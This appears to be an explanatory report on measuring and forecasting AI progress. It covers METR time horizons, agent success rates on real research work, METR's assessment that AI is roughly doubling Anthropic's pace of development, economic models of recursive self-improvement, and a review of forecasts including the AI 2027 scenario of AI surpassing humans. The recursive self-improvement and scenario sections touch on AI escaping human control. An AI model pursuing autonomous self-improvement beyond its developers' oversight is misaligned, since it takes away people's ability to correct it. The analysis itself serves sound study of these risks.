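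The time horizon is measured in hours, a real unit, but Lewis shows that hours don't measure capability either. METR estimates a horizon of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to hours, the step between them was larger than all earlier progress in AI. If each doubling of the horizon is an equal gain in capability, the step was worth just over one doubling, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Few people would accept the first interpretation, but METR's data can't rule it out.

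Lewis also warns against treating the ECI and the time horizon as independent evidence. Benchmark writers choose tasks to suit current models, because a test that every model passes or every model fails is useless. Both measures showed progress speeding up in 2024, and a change in how researchers built their tests could explain both results. The agreement between Naam's rule of thumb and METR's doubling times is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

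Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, follows a differently shaped curve. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In 2026 OpenAI published its own figures and proposed that companies use the measure for comparisons. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, highlights how little perplexity differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period the time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The measure captures only the first stage of training, when a model learns from a mass of text, and misses the later stages, when developers train it to reason and use tools. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve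 may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

Lewis's argument shows that statements such as "AI became twice as capable this year" have no clear meaning. It is a weaker objection to narrower statements. For example, the best models completed half of a set of five-hour tasks in late 2025 and half of a set of much longer tasks in 2026. A manager deciding what to hand over to an agent can use these results without a general scale of capability. The difficulty is judging whether the company's own work resembles the tasks.

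### What happens on real work

AI companies can now answer part of that question from their own records. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave the share of real research tasks that its agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates had at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed at most tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs, 29% at building training environments and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour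 research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to estimate that the 80% time horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI estimate to allow for impossible assignments and faulty tools. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR's units gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

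A rough calculation from OpenAI's table supports the order of magnitude. If the tasks in the two rows last three and six hours on average, fitting METR's logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. The 50% horizon therefore grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported. But Naam also finds that reliable performance on real tasks has grown far more slowly than one would predict from the benchmarks.

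Part of the gap exists because METR and companies measure hours differently. METR times people new to a task, while a company estimates how long its own staff, who know the code and the project's history, would take. Naam reports that METR's testers may take up to ten times as long as a specialist in the field. If they do take ten times as long, a task that takes a specialist 20 minutes counts as more than three hours on METR's scale, and the remaining gap shrinks from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times. This is the most favourable case for the benchmark, because ten is the top of the range.

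METR's tasks also differ in kind from much real work. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, because a program has to mark them, and researchers leave out whatever can't be marked that way. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. A change to a program can pass every test and still be unusable because it is badly organised or has no documentation. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's staff found mistakes needing substantial human correction in work that agents had apparently finished.

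Real assignments are sometimes impossible as well. Suppose one task in ten has unclear instructions or depends on a broken tool. Even a perfect agent could then succeed at most 90% of the time, and an agent would have to complete 89% of the feasible tasks to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon most, which may help explain why it has moved so little.

OpenAI's records could also be biased in the opposite direction. The company warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If researchers once gave agents only simple three-hour tasks and now give them hard ones too, the success rate will understate how much better the agents have become. To separate the agents' improvement from the change in tasks, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same assignments, as METR does with its test. Both sources of evidence are therefore incomplete,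 because METR's fixed tasks are too tidy and the real work in company records changes over time.

### Tasks that need judgment

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models by trial and error on tasks that software can check automatically, such as writing programs or proofs. This method is much harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher picks a new line of inquiry. METR therefore included judgment in its November tests. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating the quality of philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

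Models are improving on these tasks too. METR's researchers rated test designs by recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and designs by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But these ratings don't give a rate of growth, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Researchers can also compare people and agents by cost on work where the hard part is choosing what to try. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% of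 speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend on the same problem. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and it did not test any models released in the autumn.

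OpenAI's researchers report a similar division of labour. They still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Most say people came up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in the early stages of training said an agent had suggested important ones. Another such specialist claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

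## What drives the pace, and is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI models improve because companies buy more chips, find better algorithms, collect more useful data and hire more researchers. Since late 2025, AI has probably become another cause, because models now do part of the research behind their successors. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR estimated in November 2026 that progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence METR found most informative.

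### Chips, money, algorithms, data and people

Training compute grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, as the OECD paper by Calvino and colleagues noted. Cheaper chips account for little of that. The two graphics processors that Baily and colleagues compared, from 2007 and 2024, imply that a dollar bought about 27% more computing each year. At that rate, a developer that wants 4.4 times as much computing each year has to spend roughly 3.5 times as much, so spending of $100 million on a training run would grow to about $4 billion in three years. Chips designed for AI have improved faster than those two, which reduces the spending needed, but it still has to multiply every year.

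Revenue has kept up so far. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

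Anthropic's growth has slowed since. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, a rate that would multiply revenue 4.7-fold over a full year. That is still enough to pay for 3.5 times as much computing, though with less room to spare.

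Chips and electricity may run short before money does. A chip factory or a power station takes years to build, so a developer whose needs triple within a year has to outbid others for what already exists. Export controls further limit Chinese developers.

Up to 2024, better algorithms halved the compute needed for training about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. This gain multiplies with the gain from using more compute, so a developer that used 4.4 times as much compute with algorithms 2.8 times as efficient could train as though it had about 12 times as much compute. Researchers call the product "effective compute". Progress in algorithms is limited by new ideas, which get harder to find because researchers find the easy improvements first.

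Growth in useful data is harder to measure. Text is yielding less than it did, but developers can write new practice tasks for reinforcement learning wherever software can check the answers. The supply of researchers grows more slowly than compute, because companies compete for a limited number of specialists and a new one takes years to train. If AI can do some of researchers' work, it changes this input more than any other.

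### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, algorithms and spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

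The central public measurement is the AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October.

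The result depends on how METR calculates it. Across other reasonable choices it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, perhaps because the company tuned them less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. Or Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case part of its speed-up does not reflect faster progress across the field. METR, drawing also on the unpublished evidence, judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its staff did not all agree.

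METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since scores began rising faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

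AI mostly works as an assistant at Anthropic. METR found that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". By Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR, quoted by thezvi, it gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company could remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes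 would be commercially harmful and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

There is a real trade-off in that, but it leaves one of the two main numbers much harder for outsiders to check. METR could describe the method behind the 1.9, while the 80% rests largely on evidence that nobody outside METR and Anthropic has seen. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

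METR lists other ways the index could be wrong besides its focus on tasks that are easy to check. The index may overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, since later progress would then look fast by comparison. It may understate the acceleration if some growth rates are still rising, or if the index has lagged behind what models can do in practice. Mathematics may be an example of this lag. Rodriguez notes that AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, in a year when AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

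The finding matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for this situation. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data, according to Rodriguez. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, because the 95% interval around METR's 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

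In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

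### Could money explain it instead?

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic is spending much more. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that some sceptics thought the METR study was not empirically rigorous enough, partly because of the redactions. Others observed that Anthropic's capabilities seem to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. The sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves.

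METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but it did so before October 2025 as well, and steady growth in an input cannot explain a change in pace. However, a company also pays for the compute researchers use to test ideas, for data, for staff and for running AI agents. Faster growth in any of these could raise the pace while training compute stayed on its old trend.

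Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same spending. If Anthropic pays for thousands of agents that write code and run experiments, an economist can count the result as a return on spending, while METR counts it as AI speeding up research. Both descriptions would be correct. The explanations differ on whether the same money would have produced the same progress if spent on additional staff and ordinary experiments. Anthropic's records of headcount and agent spending would help answer that, and METR saw both, but the published version does not settle it.

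The philosopher Toby Ord offers a narrower objection. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. This is compatible with METR's statement about compute, because a company can buy compute in a few large steps and still stay on its long-run trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were never METR's main reason and are just the part that Anthropic left in. Ord's correction therefore weakens the public case for a doubling, and readers can't check the rest of the case themselves.

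New methods can also raise the pace without AI doing any research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. People invented that technique, and if they find another as good every few years, measured capability will grow faster from time to time without any feedback from AI.

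### How a twelvefold gain becomes a twofold one

Anthropic's employees describe far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The two numbers can both be right if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 55 of them go 12 times faster. Those 55 days shrink to 4.6 and the other 45 don't change, so the project takes 49.6 days, about half as long. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 45 days, a speed-up of 2.2. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to AI making between 25% and 73% of the work 12 times faster. Any large further gain has to come from the remaining 45 days, in which people choose directions,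 judge results and wait for experiments.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reaches a similar answer with a different method. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic progress. At the growth rates given above, training compute doubles about 2.1 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.5 times, for a total of 3.6 doublings. For the total to reach 7.3 while training compute grows at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to double 5.1 times a year, or 3.4 times as often as before. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

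Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and a company speeds up only the thinking, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of thinking. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff members report.

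The two numbers are compatible, but both could still be wrong. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In an earlier METR trial (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

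Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. That estimate came before Anthropic announced Mythos. Taken together with the October polls, it would mean the speed-up grew more than sevenfold within a year, but more likely the two measured different things or the polls are too high.

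The amount of code provides a check that does not depend on opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that even after allowing for non-coding work, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

For example, if code and other work contribute equally to research and can partly substitute for each other, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If they cannot substitute for each other at all, some of the other work must also have sped up, because with faster coding alone, engineers would have run out of useful code to write before producing eight times as much.

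Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A reader of the post on LessWrong argued for doubt because, when code is easier to write, a team can test more ideas, including many it would once have thought not worth the effort. The number of good ideas may therefore rise much less than the amount of code. Among the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, releases also rose far less than code.

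### When does the loop feed itself?

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It says it has not reached this point and does not regard it as inevitable. Hyperdimensional uses "weak recursion" for the much more common case in which a technology is a key input into making more of itself. AI already fits that description. Whether progress keeps accelerating or speeds up once and then settles down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

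Growth economists describe this with an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is the capability of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if researchers duplicate one another's work it is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

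g = L^λ / A^β

When people do all the research, a company has to keep adding effort to hold the growth rate g steady, because the denominator A^β rises as capability A grows. With λ and β both equal to 1, each doubling of capability halves the growth rate unless effort doubles too.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in step with A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives

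g = A^(λ−β)

and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows the time that each successive doubling of capability takes if the first takes six months.

| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation gives infinite capability after about 46 months. That cannot happen, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow progress before then. In the bottom row, AI does all of its own research and progress still slows down.

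Which row applies is uncertain, because estimates of λ and β for AI research are poor. Past growth gives a rough estimate of their ratio, because when growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth of A divided by the growth of L, both measured in doublings. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about 1.5 times a year. If research effort doubled once a year over the same period, the ratio is 1.5 and the loop accelerates. If effort grew as fast as training compute, at 2.1 doublings a year, the ratio is 0.7 and the loop fades. The result depends on how one counts effort, and companies do not publish enough about their researchers and experiments for outsiders to choose between the two.

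Other fields give little guidance. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, sets λ to 1 and estimates β at about 3.1 for the American economy as a whole but only 0.2 for computer chips. On these estimates, chip research would pass the test easily, but research across the economy would fail it by a wide margin. A newer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, uses simple models of how AI may speed up AI research to study whether forecasters should expect capabilities to accelerate (METR, 2026).

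A year of scores from Anthropic cannot settle the matter either, because a one-time doubling of the pace and the early part of a continuing acceleration look much alike over twelve months. Cotra does infer from the data that AI has to help more each month just to keep progress at double speed, since human staff are growing at about their old rate while new ideas get harder to find. If the doubled pace lasts through 2027, AI's help must have kept growing.

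### Experiments need chips

The condition λ > β assumes that adding AI researchers is as good as adding research effort of every kind. But a researcher has to train a model to test a new training idea. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are limited by compute for experiments rather than by researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

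The result depends heavily on the weight given to compute. Effort can be written as L = C^α · H^(1−α), where C is compute for experiments, H is thinking by people and AI, and α (alpha) is the weight on compute. Cotra's model sets α at 0.5. The Gemini researcher's guess implies about 0.7, because 10^0.7 is roughly 5. At 0.7, tripling the pace of algorithmic discovery through thinking alone takes 39 times as much thinking, compared with nine times at 0.5. The twelvefold gain in the staff reports would then be too small to explain METR's doubling.

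The feedback condition also gets stricter. If AI does the thinking and the compute for experiments stays fixed, growth accelerates only when λ(1−α) is greater than β, so λ must be more than twice β in Cotra's version and more than 3.3 times β in the other. The rough ratios above, 0.7 and 1.5, are below both thresholds.

Better algorithms may relax this limit, because they also reduce the computing power required for each experiment. If a team can learn what it needs from small models, each gain in efficiency lets it run more experiments on the same chips. Effort then rises in step with capability again, and the original condition returns. But if ideas must be tested on models as large as the best ones, most of this benefit disappears, because the best models keep growing.

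Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and thinking, the same measure of how easily one input replaces another that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would let AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they got −0.10, which is practically zero. At zero, extra thinking can't make up for missing compute, so the supply of chips for experiments limits how fast research can go. Because the two models gave such different results for the same four companies, the public data do little to settle whether compute would limit AI research.

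Better models can also loosen the limit by earning money that buys more compute. This feedback loop depends on chip factories and power stations, so it is slower than one that depends on software alone.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, chips and electricity could become the main limit later, because building a power station takes longer than 12 months.

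## How good have forecasts of AI progress been, and why do they miss?

Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting AI benchmark scores one year ahead. Over longer periods they have mostly underestimated progress, and they have been worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. The forecasts that attract the most attention are dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all mental work. Until AGI arrives, people can only check forecasts of the steps towards it, such as test scores, company revenue and growth in compute.

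### Experts, superforecasters and simple trends

In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups gave low odds to what happened in AI:

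| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

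It is fairer to count the errors on the four questions as one large mistake about the overall pace of progress than as four separate ones, because faster progress raises scores on every test at once. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

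Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still less accurate than extrapolating the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result does not prove that extrapolation would have beaten the forecasters on AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't help us decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

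Forecasts of advanced AI have shifted by many years within a short time. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 2060. A year later it was 2047. Users of Metaculus, a website that scores predictions for accuracy, put general AI about fifty years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 they expected it around 2031. Neither event has happened, so it is too early to tell which forecasts were wrong, but the early and late ones cannot both have been good.

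### A model built on computing power

The most influential forecasting model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra first estimated how many calculations it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using a weighted average of five guesses based on biology, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Cotra then estimated how fast developers' effective compute was growing and when it would reach that amount. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

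Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast to one input. Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper, but assumed that better algorithms would increase effective compute by 30% a year, when they increased it by about 200%. As a result, the model projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If training AGI takes a trillion times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, they would need about 22 years at the projected rate and about 12 at the actual one.

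Cotra's 30% came mainly from a study of image recognition in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to about every two and a half years, reasoning that researchers could not directly optimise for a kind of model that nobody had built. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and by then matching the 2012 program was an easy problem. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress received the least time of any part of the forecasting model.

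The model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised it for using single values instead of ranges for important inputs. With ranges, the uncertainty about algorithms would have made early dates look more likely.

When John Crox put measured growth rates into an extended version of Tom Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. This shows that the model's structure was reasonable, but the new date is itself a forecast that nobody can check yet. The blogger Scott Alexander is not a neutral judge of which date looks right, because he also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

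### Forecasting a single year

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. The 421 respondents mostly came through its newsletter and social media. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
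| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
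| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts look very good on two benchmarks and reasonable on two others, but some respondents could use results that came out while the survey was open. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement.

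Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Some did not extrapolate the trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking skills would bring unwelcome attention. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did.

Respondents were most clearly wrong about revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since the three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so the forecast was too low even after correcting the starting figure. Respondents overestimated the rise in public concern, which barely changed.

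AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that respondents predicted benchmark scores about right and gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" put the world on course to reach it then. The survey gives little support for that inference, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. The two groups disagreed about what high scores would lead to, and a survey of scores cannot settle that.

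### Grading a written scenario

A scenario is a story about the future detailed enough for readers to check later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and ends up with AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published it.

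AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own scenario with what happened. Across the measurable predictions, progress averaged about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The group's estimate of how much AI had sped up research was also much lower than the scenario's, partly because the group decided it had overestimated the speed-up at the starting point.

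The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the group preferred to average by category. On METR's 80% time horizon, AI had progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model in which automated coding arrives in early 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published alongside the scenario, because that graph contained an error. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

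The group also used the marks to forecast that, if progress stays at 65% of the scenario's speed, the explosive part should run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. In November the group concluded that the speed-up METR had reported at Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario. By that measure, progress had gone from well behind the scenario to ahead of it in less than a year.

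### How one group's dates moved

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date of AI doom from 2027 to the 2030s. Most of these reports compared the year his group had called most likely, 2027, with its newer medians, the dates by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances every year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2030.

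AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median forecasts for roughly the same milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, though the earliest entries use looser definitions. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

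| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The real delay in their forecasts during 2025 was therefore less than three years for Kokotajlo and less than four for Lifland. Part of it came from a new model the group released in December 2025. This model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous model's, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

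The dates moved earlier again in the spring. METR's revised test showed faster growth, and new models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also became more impressed with what agents could do. Kokotajlo's estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation of coding fell from three years in January to one year in April. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

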